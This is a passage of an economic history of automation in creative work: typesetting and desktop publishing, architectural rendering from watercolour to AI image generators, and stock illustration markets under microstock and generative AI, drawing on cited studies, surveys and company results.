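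Publishing outside newspapers also grew. By Webb's figures, book, magazine and miscellaneous publishing employed 176,000 people in 1987 and 300,000 about twenty years later, plus some 50,000 people running very small publishing businesses. Cheaper page production probably helped, since a publisher no longer needed enough work to justify a typesetter. But the web arrived in the same period, and these totals don't show how much of the growth was due to either.

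Printing lost 230,000 workers over ten years, while publishing, design and advertising gained about 250,000 over twenty. Webb finds the similarity curious, but the different periods weaken the comparison, and even an exact match would not mean that the same people had moved from printing into the other fields.

Most of the new designers must have come from outside the prepress trade shops. Those shops lost about 45,000 jobs over Webb's period, while graphic design gained about 107,000 workers. If every displaced trade-shop worker had become a designer, they would have made up 42% of that increase. The true share was probably much lower, since some must have retired or found other work. The 45,000 excludes typesetters employed by newspapers and printers, some of whom may also have moved into design.

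It is harder to say what share of typesetters made the change. According to the 2006 description of desktop publishers, those with more artistic talent and further education might find work in graphic design. But designers usually enter the field with a bachelor's degree, which a mid-career typesetter was unlikely to have. Brown describes the gain in designers' control and the loss of print workers' jobs as two sides of the same change. A New York Times compositor with 26 years in the trade said in the documentary *Farewell Etaoin Shrdlu* that knowledge of the trade was "all locked up in a little box now called a computer". A designer who bought a computer got much of that knowledge without hiring a compositor. On this evidence, people who had not been typesetters took most of the new jobs, although some typesetters surely became designers.

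### The tool and the decline of print

The large decline in print cannot explain the first of these losses, which were in typesetting. Typesetting employment began to fall after 1988, but employment in commercial printing did not peak until mid-1998, at almost 830,000 by Webb's count. In January 1989 the Los Angeles Times' *Printing Industry Presses On in Big Way* described a thriving trade whose customers could bring in pages they had composed on a personal computer.

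Between 1987 and 1992, a period that included a recession, trade typesetting lost 31% of its employees, according to the Census Bureau. Bookbinding lost 7%, and platemaking grew by 22%. A general fall in demand for print would have hurt the binders too, so, by this rough comparison, the new tools probably caused most of the typesetters' job losses.

After 2000, the two causes overlap. Printing Impressions dates the most recent peak in print volume to mid-2000 and attributes most of the job losses that followed to falling volume. It identifies desktop publishing, which was still changing the industry after more than fifteen years, as the cause of the shift in jobs from printing to creative firms. Newspapers, which employed many layout staff, shrank from 458,000 employees in 1990 to 183,000 in 2016, according to infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing &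 Other Media* (2016).

Recent job losses in printing owe little to labour-saving machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Printing and Related Support Activities* shows that output fell every year from 2022 to 2025, by about 15% in total. Output per hour also fell, by about 7%, so the industry was not producing the same amount with fewer people. The industry employed about 336,000 people in October 2026.

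Desktop publishing jobs have declined much faster than printing jobs. Total printing employment had just dropped below 600,000 when Webb wrote, within a few years of the 2006 count of desktop publishers. If the number of desktop publishers had since fallen only in proportion to printing jobs, about 18,000 would be left, roughly four times the actual figure. The comparison is crude, because only about a quarter of desktop publishers worked in the printing industry in 2006. It also treats the decline of print as separate from desktop publishing, whereas Webb argues that desktop publishing did more than the internet to cause that decline, because it made material for the new media cheap to produce.

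## What happened to the people who draw buildings before they are built?

An architectural rendering is a picture of a building that does not exist yet. The specialists who make them go by several names, including renderer, architectural illustrator and visualisation artist. Computers have done part of the work since the 1980s, and for much of that time the specialists' customers could buy the same software. Most desktop publishing jobs disappeared in that situation, but specialist renderers are still in business in late 2026. Architects now make many of the quicker images themselves, and an ordinary image costs much less than it did in the 1990s, partly because of cheaper labour abroad.

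### Who pays for the picture

People without training find plans and elevations hard to read, so developers commission renderings to persuade planning boards, lenders and future tenants. Architects commission them to win competitions. The San Diego architect Rob Quigley said in the Los Angeles Times' *Making Architecture Art* (1991) that the rendering mattered more than the architecture, because a lay person "has to base his entire decision on the rendering".

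The artist has to flatter the building without misrepresenting it. Al Forster, a watercolourist in the same article, said clients asked all the time for tall buildings to look shorter. He once left out a neighbouring tower whose views a new high-rise would have blocked, but refused to move Point Loma, a local headland, to make a backdrop for a condominium project. Ron Roberts, an architect on the city council, complained that an illustration was too often "a creative way of lying". Whatever tool the artist uses, the finishing work includes answering for the picture's accuracy.

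### From watercolour to image generator

*Beyond Architectural Illustration* (2013) describes Hugh Ferriss, who left a New York architect's office in 1915, as the first freelance architectural renderer. To make a rendering by hand, an artist read the plans, chose a viewpoint, worked out where every edge of the building would appear from there, and drew and coloured the result. When Maude Scott interviewed the Seattle renderer Bill Hook in 1995 for *Is the computer mightier than the brush?*, a typical watercolour took him 100 to 180 hours. Hook's first sketches were sometimes the architects' first three-dimensional view of their own building, and occasionally they disliked it and changed the design.

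Computers took over the geometry first. *Hand & CAD* (2015), an illustrator's memoir, describes an office that bought its first computer-aided design (CAD) machine in 1985. It was meant for simple technical drawings, but the illustrator printed out circles in perspective and used them to draw a curved façade by hand. CAD also spread gradually in Germany from the mid-1980s, according to *Rendering/Visualisierung* (Locher, Lengyel and colleagues, 2024).

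Large studios gained more. Carlos Diniz's studio in Los Angeles made 22 paintings of Canary Wharf, a huge development planned for London's docklands. In *Artist Makes Work of Architects Come Alive* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), Diniz said that the commission would have been too complex for the studio's artists before CAD, and that the computer now did "all the donkey work". The design was still sketchy, so the artists invented much of the architecture. *Drawing Power* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that a former cartoonist at the studio specialised in drawing the people.

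Rendering software then took over the drawing itself. 3D Studio, an early and popular package, came out in 1990 (Architizer, *8 Renderings That Represent the Epic Evolution of Architectural Visualization*, 2022). The artist built or imported a 3D model, gave each surface a material, placed the lights, added trees and people, and set the camera. The program then calculated how light would bounce around the scene. Even on recent workstations, an image typically took 30 to 90 minutes to compute, according to Architecture Lab's *How AI Reshaped the Render and What It Still Can't Build*, and a difficult one could take about 14 hours.

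Once the model existed, a second view took little extra work. Robert Watts, another San Diego illustrator, could print a building from several angles and let the client choose. But the computer needed more information than a painter, who could gloss over gaps in the plans. Ron Lloyd's imaging firm in Seattle could not start until the plans were about 75% complete. Lloyd considered the accuracy a selling point. Renderings of a local grain terminal had made it look much smaller than it turned out to be, and Lloyd refused to remove even an unsightly post if it was in the plans.

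Real-time engines such as Unreal Engine, Twinmotion and Enscape removed most of the wait for renders. They compute each view fast enough for someone to move through the model, so an architect can see a change of material or daylight while still designing. Someone still has to choose the view, furnish the scene and check it, but the architect can do this. Architecture Lab describes rendering, once a separate job that practices often outsourced, as being absorbed into design.

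AI image generators, which became widely available in 2022, could produce a convincing picture from a typed description. The early ones were of limited use to architects because a description could not control the exact width of a window. In February 2023, researchers at Stanford published ControlNet, a method that lets the user supply the edges from a sketch or CAD drawing, or a map of how far each surface is from the viewer. The generator then follows that geometry while the description sets the style. Other tools, such as Veras, take the geometry directly from the architect's design model. The generator adds light, materials, planting and people in one step, producing a concept image in less than two minutes.

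The person's remaining work is mostly choosing and checking. Architecture Lab reports that a general image generator asked for five floors may draw seven, and that a second view may show a different building. *The Drawing is dead, Long live the Drawing!* (Banfi and Bartolomei, 2026) compares AI with older drawing tools and distinguishes a plausible image from a coherent design. It found AI most effective for exploring and communicating ideas but still weak at controlling geometry.

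Some customers don't mind inaccurate images. SAO Architects' *Architects Now Use AI Renders. Here's Why It's a Problem* (2026) describes a developer's images from the generator Midjourney, which were made without a model or floor plan. The ceiling heights were impossible and the window bars did not match the engineering, but the developer saw no problem. This account comes from a single practitioner, who makes renderings for a living. But if such customers are common, specialists could lose work well before AI can match their accuracy.

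### What an image cost

Prices for renderings are available only as scattered figures from newspapers, forums and sellers. The lowest is $50, from a letter dated 18 February 2005 in which a man calling himself Bob Yang, of Splendo Net Studio in China, offered house drawings to American firms and proposed to become their "rendering factory". Rashid (2005), in *The End is near*, posted the letter on a forum for users of the design program ArchiCAD, where one member thought it "could be an industry killer".

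The offer was probably misleading. Another member, Rick Thompson, telephoned the owner of houseplans.com, a customer Yang had mentioned, who had bought renderings for about 900 house plans, but at $100 each. The owner later wrote that the letter was a fake, sent by a man who had been dismissed by the real supplier and had no technicians. Yang continued to defend the business on the forum. Perhaps nobody paid the $50 asking price, and the $100 figure comes from a second-hand report of a bulk order for simple pictures.

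Two other online sources give prices from between the 1990s and today. New York Document Scanning's 2007 advertisement, *architectural rendering*, offered the work at $8 an hour. In a forum discussion, *Going rate for a professional 3D rendering?*, an American artist quoted $500 to $700 per image in 2013 and admitted to undercharging to build a clientele.

| Year | Work | Price per image | Quality of the evidence |
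|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Canary Wharf paintings, Los Angeles studio | About $34,000 | Los Angeles Times; total fee divided by 22, top of the market |
| 1991 | Illustration taking about a week, San Diego | Up to $2,000 | Los Angeles Times; hand and computer work together |
| 1995 | Watercolour, Seattle | From $4,000 | Scott; one well-known artist |
| 1995 | Computer image, Seattle | $2,000 to $5,000, further views about half | Scott; one firm |
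| 2005 | House picture from China, bulk order | $100 | Rashid's forum thread; second-hand |
| 2013 | Photorealistic image, United States | $500 to $700 | Forum; one anonymous artist |
| 2026 | Photorealistic exterior, outsourced | $400 to $4,000 | Architecture Lab; drawn largely from sellers |

Prices differ as much between artists in the same period as they do over time. San Diego's illustrators charged less in 1991 than Seattle's did in 1995, and the Canary Wharf fee paid for design ideas as well as pictures. At most, these figures show that a commissioned image usually cost a few thousand dollars in the mid-1990s and often costs about $1,000 now. Architecture Lab puts most current commissions, including interiors, between $800 and $1,500. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1995, so the fall in real terms is steeper.

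### Better software or cheaper labour?

As software improved, work also moved to countries with lower wages. A Shenzhen company founded in 2001 claims about 500 rendering artists in its Architect Magazine profile, *LiFang Vision Technology CO.,LTD*. By August 2005, a Boston Society of Architects survey had found growing interest in offshore firms among Massachusetts architects (Hillman, 2005). Indian firms doing such work paid new architecture graduates 10,000 to 12,000 rupees a month, according to The Outsourcing News' *Architectural outsourcing* (2006). This was about twice what medium-sized Indian practices paid, but only around $250.

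Architects were slower to send work abroad than the wage gap might suggest. In *does architects like outsourcing viz jobs*, a discussion that lyca (2007) started, another artist replied that few offices yet felt comfortable sending their 3D work to India or China. The British trade magazine Urban Realm warned that offshore modellers were cheaper and faster but often misread drawings and clients' wishes. In *Against All Odds, Architectural Rendering By Hand is Back* (2015), an illustrator recommended hand sketches for directing outside digital renderers. The price per image does not include the cost of this supervision. Even so, the Atlanta architect Melody Harclerode (2011) observed that computer renderings could be cheaper than hand-drawn ones, especially when a foreign company made them.

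Comparing prices within one city is the best way to isolate the effect of software. In Seattle in 1995, a first computer image cost $2,000 to $5,000 and a watercolour started at $4,000, so the ranges overlapped. Additional computer views cost about half as much, but Hook also sold several watercolours together for up to $8,000. Software had therefore brought only a modest saving by then, at least for buyers of good work in Seattle.

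Comparing artists who use similar software in different countries would isolate the effect of wages. In 2008, someone in the forum discussion of going rates wrote that Eastern European artists would match American quality for a third of the price. Anonymous claims like this often come from sellers, but lower prices for similar work are believable, since foreign artists used much the same programs. Thompson, for instance, sent work to an ArchiCAD user in Hungary.

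Even with perfect records, there would be no single correct way to divide the fall between the two causes. Suppose a picture takes 100 hours by hand or 25 by computer, and labour costs $40 an hour at home or $8 abroad. The $40 is roughly what Hook earned, the $8 is the rate in the 2007 advertisement, and the 25 hours are invented.

| | Labour at home | Labour abroad |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $4,000 | $800 |
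| By computer | $1,000 | $200 |

The price falls by $3,800 in all. The software saves $3,000 of that (79%) if it comes first, and the cheaper labour saves $3,200 (84%) if it comes first. Whichever comes first accounts for about four fifths of the fall, because each reduces the dollar amount the other saves.

In practice, most of this work could move offshore only after the software arrived. An architect can send a digital model to Shenzhen and get an image back the same way, but Hook's way of working, with soil samples on the drawing table and repeated conversations with the architect, is hard to do at a distance. Foreign competition then put pressure on prices at home, so American prices don't measure the effect of software alone either. A forecaster who attributes the whole price fall to automation will overestimate what the software did. In the example, software cut the labour in each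 picture to a quarter, but the price fell to a twentieth.

### What architects and artists report about AI

AI has spread quickly through British architecture practices. The Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) found in its surveys that 41% of practices used AI at least occasionally in 2024, 59% in 2025 and 74% in 2026 (Croft and Benz, 2026, *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*). The most common use is early-stage design visualisation, reported by 56% of the practices that use AI, or about four in ten of all practices.

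American architects seemed much slower to adopt AI. In a survey that the American Institute of Architects released in March 2025, 53% had experimented with AI but only 6% used it regularly, according to Architectural Record. These figures aren't directly comparable with RIBA's, because the two institutes asked different questions and RIBA's figures include practices that use AI only occasionally.

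*Big-name studios encouraging architects to use AI*, from the architecture magazine Dezeen, is the clearest report of work moving in-house. It found that studios increasingly make renderings themselves that they would typically have sent to visualisation firms, at a fraction of the time and cost. Of 25 leading studios that encourage AI use, 16 generate images with it. Xavier De Kestelier of the practice Hassell said that staff without specialist rendering skills could now produce high-end images. The Danish firm CF Møller estimated that its use of the image-retouching program Photoshop had fallen by 80%, which suggests that AI is also taking over some finishing work. Another 27 studios declined to comment or did not reply, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Dezeen also did not count commissions lost by visualisation firms.

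The software company Chaos also surveyed nearly 800 people in November 2025 for its *AI in Architecture Report 2026*. A paid article in Dezeen reports that 69% of them were somewhat satisfied with AI's output and 19% were very satisfied. Chaos sells rendering software, including AI tools, so these numbers are a reason to look for independent evidence but can't replace it.

Renderers mostly say that AI is taking the cheap and early-stage work. White Birch Studios' *Old timers opinion on AI Renderings* (2025), by a renderer who started with pencil and paper, says that AI suits customers who care most about cost, but that these are not the author's clients. Three months later, White Birch Studios (2026) predicted that some clients would use AI for quick concepts while others would still pay for polished, accurate images. One artist who commented on a poll by RebusFarm, which serves the rendering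 trade, expected demand to shrink even if high-end artists remained essential.

Artists use AI as well. Ricardo Eloy, in *AI in Architectural Visualization*, reports from a 2025 trade survey that some use it to generate concepts and improve images, while others doubt its quality and worry about losing creative control. Architecture Lab says architecture firms used to pay outside studios to explore options and now hire them mainly for accurate final images. These accounts agree, but most come from people who would like high-end work to be safe from AI.

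A drop in commissions would not prove that AI was responsible, because the trade depends on how much developers build. Realtid's *Byggkrisen tog arkitekternas jobb* (2026) reports that a construction slump emptied Sweden's architecture offices, and that AI may now let them increase revenue without rehiring. The Construction Industry Council's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) reports that 59% of practices in RIBA's survey expected AI to reduce staff across the profession, but that RIBA saw no clear evidence of sector-wide cuts by July. The survey covers architects' practices, so it would not show job losses at independent rendering studios.

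### Replaced, or pushed upmarket?

This history supports two readings. Each tool may have replaced a group of specialists, or it may have raised the standard of a saleable image, so that clients still had a reason to pay a specialist. The White Birch author remembers that after the design programs SketchUp and Revit arrived, around 2000, anybody could make a rendering, and people who did not improve their skills "were gone within a couple of years". The author studied composition and colour, took up photography, and got busier, with better projects. This testimony fits both readings, since some people left and the occupation survived. But it comes from someone who stayed, and those who left may have been good artists whose clients wanted something cheaper.

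Some evidence that standards rose comes from sources other than survivors' memories. In 1995 Lloyd expected cheap programs to match the firm's current images within a few years, and planned to stay ahead by improving quality and adding animation and virtual reality. The firm was already selling interactive displays for $30,000 to $100,000. Architecture Lab reports that prices for outsourced images held steady in the years before AI. If artists had used faster computers only to make the same pictures in less time, competition should have pushed those prices down. The stable prices suggest that artists spent much of the saved time on making better pictures, although the figures come largely from sellers.

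Standards can keep rising because a rendering often has to beat a rival's. Escondido, in San Diego County, held a competition for its civic centre in 1984. Charles Slert, a member of the winning team, considered Dave Purcell's watercolours "absolutely essential" to the victory, partly because another finalist's pictures showed a bleak desert setting. Once every competitor can afford a decent image, having one no longer helps anyone win. A bank or planning board that only needs to understand the building has less reason to pay for something better.

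A higher standard has not always meant more realism. In 1995 Hook was busier than ever, and thought that hand work gained value as computers made it rare. The New York renderer Ernest Burden recalls, in 6sqft's *Inside the mind of Ernest Burden*, that clients once seemed to want only large, very detailed pictures in ink or airbrush, until Tom Schaller's expressive watercolours won them over. Artists could escape cheaper competition by offering a look that the software of the time could not produce. AI makes that harder, because an image generator can imitate a watercolour as easily as a photograph.

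The rising standard is the better explanation of why the trade lasted through the software era. It is a weaker guide to the AI era, because it kept specialists employed only while they could meet the new standard and their customers could not. In 2026, specialists still have that advantage because they can show a real design accurately from several views, but tools that work from the architect's own model are meant to let customers do the same.

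### Has the phase ended?

The semi-automated phase began in about 1988 if Diniz's studio counts as the first clear saving of labour, or by 1995 if the phase must have reached the ordinary market. Even in 1995, Alex Bennett of Lloyd's firm said that computers had taken over the market for architectural images "only minimally".

The employment rule cannot give an end date because no official employment series covers architectural renderers separately. Official American projections cover drafters, who make technical drawings, but renderers may work as architects, illustrators or animators. The few headcounts are not comparable. In 1995 Seattle had about 40 architectural illustrators, and the American Society of Architectural Perspectivists had 300 members worldwide. LiFang alone later claimed more rendering artists than the society had members. Those members were never the whole trade, but the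 comparison shows how employment could have grown worldwide even if American illustrators were losing work. The society, now called ASAI, recently judged its 39th international competition, so the specialists have not disappeared.

Under the removal rule, whether the semi-automated phase has ended depends on the kind of image. It has probably ended for early concept pictures at the leading studios that now make their own with AI, but not for final images, which many practices still commission from specialists when the stakes are high. Trials of AI agents on paid freelance projects, some architectural, come closer to a direct test of whether the specialist can be removed. Rendering remains a censored case until final images no longer need a specialist. Its phase has lasted at least 31 years counting from 1995, or 38 counting from 1988.

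## What happened to stock illustration, first with cheap online libraries and then with AI?

A stock image is a photograph or illustration that its maker puts in a library for any customer to license. Unlike architectural renderers, who work to order, a stock illustrator draws the picture first and hopes somebody will want it. During the 2000s, cheap online libraries cut the maker's earnings from a few hundred dollars a sale to a few dollars or less, but people still made every picture. Since 2022, AI has been able to make the pictures too. On one of the largest marketplaces, the number of people uploading pictures made without AI soon fell by about a fifth, while total sales rose. Shutterstock, another large library, lost a sixth of its subscribers in the year to September 2026.

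### How a stock picture earns money

Most customers are businesses, bloggers and journalists. Someone writing about petrol prices, for example, might search for a picture of a woman filling up her car. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) describes a marketplace with almost half a billion images and videos, where customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. The licence lasts as long as the subscription. The maker, called a contributor, receives 33% of the price. If a customer pays $30 a month for ten images, the contributor gets about $1 of the $3 paid for each.

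The marketplace charges the same price for every image, and Getty Images, iStock and Adobe Stock each charge a single price for most of theirs. Contributors cannot attract customers by charging less, so their income depends on how many of their images sell and how often.

Most stock pictures never sell. Stock Performer's *Is AI Killing the Stock Industry?* draws on the sales records of contributors who use the company's tracking software. Of the files they had uploaded to Adobe Stock since 2022, 87% had not sold by May 2023. The average file earned 3.75 cents a month, so a contributor needed about 27,000 files to earn $1,000 a month.

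### The first price collapse

Some contributors were still earning a few hundred dollars a sale when microstock libraries arrived in the years before 2010. These libraries sold images online at very low prices and accepted pictures from almost anyone with a decent camera. Shutterstock then did so well with subscriptions that other agencies rushed to copy it, and customers could buy an image for cents. By 2023, the contributors in Stock Performer's records received about $2.50 per download from iStockphoto, $1.22 from Adobe Stock and usually less than $1 from Shutterstock.

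That is a fall of roughly 99%. The fall was clearly very large, but its exact size and timing are uncertain because the starting figure is only the company's recollection of what contributors used to earn.

Cheap supply and distribution caused this collapse, not automation. Digital cameras removed the cost of film and let amateurs compete with professionals, and an online library could deliver the same file to thousands of customers at almost no cost. But photographers still had to find and light the scene, and illustrators still had to draw the whole picture. The semi-automated phase had not begun, because no tool had taken over a large part of the job. A forecaster who looked only at prices would date its start more than a decade too early.

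The price of a licence also differs from the price of making a picture. A contributor who receives $1 from each of 300 customers earns as much as one who receives $300 from a single customer. Contributors whose pictures sold often could therefore make up some of the income they lost on each sale.

### AI pictures enter the library

In December 2022, the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied announced that contributors could upload AI images if they labelled them, and the policy took full effect six months later. Goldberg and Lam do not name the marketplace, but it is probably Adobe Stock. According to Stock Performer, Adobe Stock was the only large agency accepting AI images in May 2023 and had enforced its rules for them since December 2022.

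The marketplace didn't allow AI-generated images of real brands, for copyright reasons, and this gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. They sorted 3.3 million images from 62,000 contributors into 1,841 small markets, each defined by a search term such as "tennis ball" or "road rage". In 395 of these markets, the search term was a brand, such as Starbucks. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in the brand markets from the change in the others to cancel out anything that affected the whole marketplace equally.

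| Change per month once the policy was in force | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | −20% |
| Active contributors | +89% | −22% |
| New images sold | +48% | −32% |

Goldberg and Lam's headline figures are lower, at 78% more images and 39% more sales, because they are changes in the natural logarithm, which understate large increases. A logarithmic change of b equals a percentage change of e^b − 1, so 0.786 means 119% more images and 0.39 means 48% more sales.

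AI pictures made up 36% of new images after the policy change. Customers evidently wanted them, since total sales rose even though sales of other pictures fell by a third. But supply grew faster than sales, and because prices were fixed, competition from AI left more pictures unsold. Before the change, 24% of new images in the affected markets sold, and the policy lowered that rate by about five percentage points.

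Sales by contributors who did not use AI fell by 32% and the number of these contributors fell by 22%, so those who stayed sold roughly 12% less each. Much of the drop in contributors came early. The number of people uploading pictures made without AI fell by 16% in the first six months after the announcement, before the policy was fully in force.

Some of them clearly switched to AI instead of leaving the marketplace, and a contributor who switches entirely also drops out of the count of people making pictures without it. In Stock Performer's records, about 13% of the contributors who uploaded to Adobe Stock were uploading AI images by May 2023. Most of these contributors used AI for either less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of their new pictures.

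Samuel Goldberg thinks the market mostly shed its weaker artists. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave", he says in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025). The evidence for this is thin. The researchers trained a model to predict from an image whether it would sell, and used its prediction as a measure of quality. Among pictures made without AI, average quality rose only 0.12 from a mean of about 49, or a quarter of one percent. They also trained the model on sales from before AI arrived, so it measures what customers liked then.

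Legal rules seem to have protected some contributors. A picture of a recognisable person needs that person's signed permission, which is awkward for an AI-generated face that may resemble a real person. In markets for pictures of people, the number of new images made without AI fell by 17%, compared with 23% in other markets. Many AI images still entered the markets for pictures of people, where total production rose by about 145%.

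The study has two main weaknesses. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, not how many times, so they may have missed changes among the bestsellers. They also studied only customers who use the marketplace, so their data leaves out companies that make their own pictures with AI and never visit a library.

The first people to sell AI images did well. Stock Performer found that an average AI image on Adobe Stock earned 17 cents a month in early 2023, more than four times the average for all files, even though a smaller share of AI images had sold (9%, against 13%). This comparison favors AI because the AI files were all recent, while the overall average included older ones. The bestsellers were mostly abstract or conceptual illustrations, and hardly any showed the smiling business people typical of stock photography. Stock Performer expected earnings per image to fall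 as more people uploaded AI images.

### Cheaper commissions in China

The closest measurement of a semi-automated phase in progress comes from Mihuashi, a Chinese platform where customers commission pictures from freelance artists. A customer posts a description and a price range, picks one of the artists who respond, and pays for the finished picture. In October 2022 hackers leaked the model behind NovelAI, a subscription service that generated anime-style images. Anyone could then run it at home for free, including people in China, who previously had little access to foreign image generators.

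Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. They compared two kinds of picture before and after the leak. The leaked model was good at *tachie*, full-length drawings of anime characters, but they thought it was unlikely to do wallpaper well.

The average price fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%. The paper's summary gives these changes as 64%, 121% and 56%, but as in the marketplace study, those figures are logarithmic changes, not percentages. Revenue is the price times the number of orders, so if they were percentages, revenue would have fallen by about 20% (0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80). The percentages above are consistent, since 0.526 × 3.35 is about 1.76.

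| *Tachie* orders, compared with wallpaper | Average price | Number of orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders posted | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Completed orders | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| Posted for personal use | −63% | 19 times as many | 7 times as much |
| Posted for commercial use | −9% | +48% | +34% |

The growth came mainly from people ordering pictures for their own use, and commercial prices barely moved. Part of the fall in the average price must therefore come from a change in the mix of orders. If thousands of new customers each want a simple, cheap picture, the average drops even if nobody pays less for the same drawing. The prices are also the lower end of the range customers offered when posting an order, so they may differ from what artists received.

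Human artists still delivered the work. Those who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders after it, so newcomers with image generators did not take over the market in the first few months. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers wanted repeated small changes, which the AI of the time could not make on its own. That left artists to finish the work by interpreting requests and correcting the picture.

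Artists completed about 3.2 times as many orders for about twice the money. Whether this left them better off depends on how long each picture took. The researchers could not observe that, or which artists used AI. Hourly earnings fell by 39% if each picture took as long as before, and rose only if AI cut the time per picture by more than 39%. Even then, artists could have worked more hours in total, because the number of posted orders rose by nearly 2% for each 1% fall in price.

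The study compares only one affected category with one unaffected category. Its very small margins of error mean little, because they do not account for anything else that made anime drawings more popular than wallpaper that winter. A new game or a fashion for online avatars would look the same as an effect of AI. Orders jumped soon after the leak, so AI is a likely cause, but the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages. The study also covers less than five months of orders, so it cannot show what happened once the tools improved or customers learned to use them.

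### Illustrators who post less

Other researchers have counted the works artists post on websites where they look for clients. In November 2022, one of the largest of these sites, DeviantArt, launched an image generator called DreamUp and at first included its members' pictures in the training data by default. Many artists were furious, and DeviantArt changed the default after two days.

*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed 4,947 DeviantArt artists who did not use AI, from January 2021 to December 2023. Of these, 4,388 were digital artists who made the kind of picture that DreamUp could imitate. The other 559 made jewellery, dolls and other crafts, and served as the comparison group. After DreamUp launched, the digital artists published 21% fewer works a month than they would have if their output had followed the craft artists' trend.

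The size of that fall is uncertain. A different statistical model puts it at 12%, which could be due to chance. Other versions that limit the influence of the most prolific or erratic artists give between 10% and 19%. The craft artists also published slightly more after the launch, which widened the gap. But the data exclude artists who deleted their accounts before Lin collected it, so the true withdrawal may have been larger.

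The artists had probably not stopped drawing. Lin found 1,467 who also had professional Instagram accounts. They posted 24% fewer works on DeviantArt, but their output on Instagram hardly changed. The decline looks more like a protest or a precaution against AI training than a loss of work. Lin also describes a study by Peukert and colleagues of a stock-image website that released 25,000 pictures for AI research. Contributors whose photographs were included cut their uploads by 40%. Uploads can therefore fall because contributors are angry about training data, even where AI has not taken any customers.

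Pixiv, a large platform for anime and manga art, offers better evidence of competition. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators who had not made AI their main tool uploaded significantly less after the launch of a prominent image generator. Comic artists were less affected. A comic needs consistent characters and style across panels, which is harder for an image generator than making a single picture.

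Viewers also bookmarked fewer illustrations. Illustrators who drew characters that AI users favoured, from series such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others. Kim and colleagues found that the more exposed illustrators began avoiding tags common on AI pictures and drawing characters from a wider range of series. A general protest against AI would presumably have involved comic artists as much as illustrators, so at least part of the decline probably reflects competition. However, bookmarks measure attention, and an illustrator can lose viewers without losing paid work.

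By contrast, artists who adopted AI published more. They made up about 11% of Lin's full sample, and those already on DeviantArt published 55 to 60% more works afterwards. The number of pictures on a platform can therefore grow even while many of its illustrators are posting less.

### Shutterstock, Getty Images and Adobe Stock

For several years, the stock agencies' accounts showed little harm from AI. Shutterstock told investors in late 2024 that AI had caused no "material displacement" of ordinary licensing, according to *The Silent Collapse* (2025), an article by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies. In February 2026, Shutterstock announced that its revenue had grown by 6% in 2025, to a record (Shutterstock, 2026).

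The growth came from the Data, Distribution and Services division, whose business includes selling images and their descriptions to companies that train AI. Shutterstock earned $104 million from such licences in 2023 and expected $250 million a year by 2027, according to CEPIC. Its customers included OpenAI and Meta, and Getty Images signed similar agreements with Nvidia and others. The payments helped hide weakness in the older business. Getty's revenue from creative stock images, for instance, fell 4.5% in 2024 while the company as a whole grew.

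Shutterstock's total revenue fell by 18% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier (Shutterstock, 2026), and by 17% in the second. In the third quarter it fell by 33%, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). The table compares that quarter with the same quarter in the two previous years, using figures from Shutterstock (2025) for the earlier years.

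| Shutterstock, third quarter | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 1,105,000 | 1,060,000 | 890,000 |
| Paid downloads | 112.3 million | 111.7 million | 90.9 million |

Shutterstock's revenue from images and other content fell 19% from a year earlier, to $158.1 million, in the third quarter of 2026. Downloads fell by almost the same percentage, so revenue per download stayed at about $1.75. Microstock had cut the price of each licence and multiplied the number sold, whereas now customers are buying fewer licences at a steady price.

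One would expect this if customers were making their own pictures. Stock Performer had warned in 2023 that agencies would suffer if large companies cancelled their subscriptions and used AI in-house. In its second-quarter results, Shutterstock (2026) blamed the fall in content revenue mainly on difficulty winning new customers, but did not say where those customers had gone.

Other problems at Shutterstock could explain part of the loss. It paid $35 million to settle an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, into how it signed up subscribers and let them cancel. If cancelling became easier, some subscribers would have left regardless of AI. Customers could also have moved to a competitor such as Adobe Stock, which offered AI pictures from outside contributors when Shutterstock did not. The loss of a sixth of one company's subscribers suggests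 that demand for stock images may be weakening, but it doesn't measure how much AI has replaced.

Revenue from training data has not filled the gap. The Shutterstock division that includes it took in $56.1 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $15.8 million in the third, 76% less than a year earlier. This income varies with when Shutterstock delivers the data, so one bad quarter does not prove that demand has disappeared. But CEPIC had already asked how long AI companies would keep paying for pictures once they had trained their models.

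Getty called off its planned $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock at the start of July 2026, even though American competition authorities had approved it (Dina, *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*, 2026). The British regulator had insisted on the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business, which licenses news pictures (Mergers & Acquisitions, *Getty Images Terminates Planned Merger With Shutterstock*, 2026). Shutterstock then wrote down the value of its business by $173.7 million in the second quarter and another $203.3 million in the third.

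Getty filed for bankruptcy protection on 21 October 2026, according to Earnings Feed's *Getty Images Holdings, Inc.: files chapter 11 and secures $143,000,000 DIP* (2026). The procedure lets it keep trading while it restructures its debts. Under the plan in Getty Images' *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026), the Getty family and an investment firm will put in up to $533 million and take the company private, while bondholders give up $270 million of debt. The company says it needs to resolve its debt and legal liabilities, and that its operations will continue as normal. The bankruptcy is weak evidence about demand for pictures, because a company can go bankrupt from borrowing too much, and the new owners evidently expect people to keep buying them.

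### Illustrators' surveys and the market data

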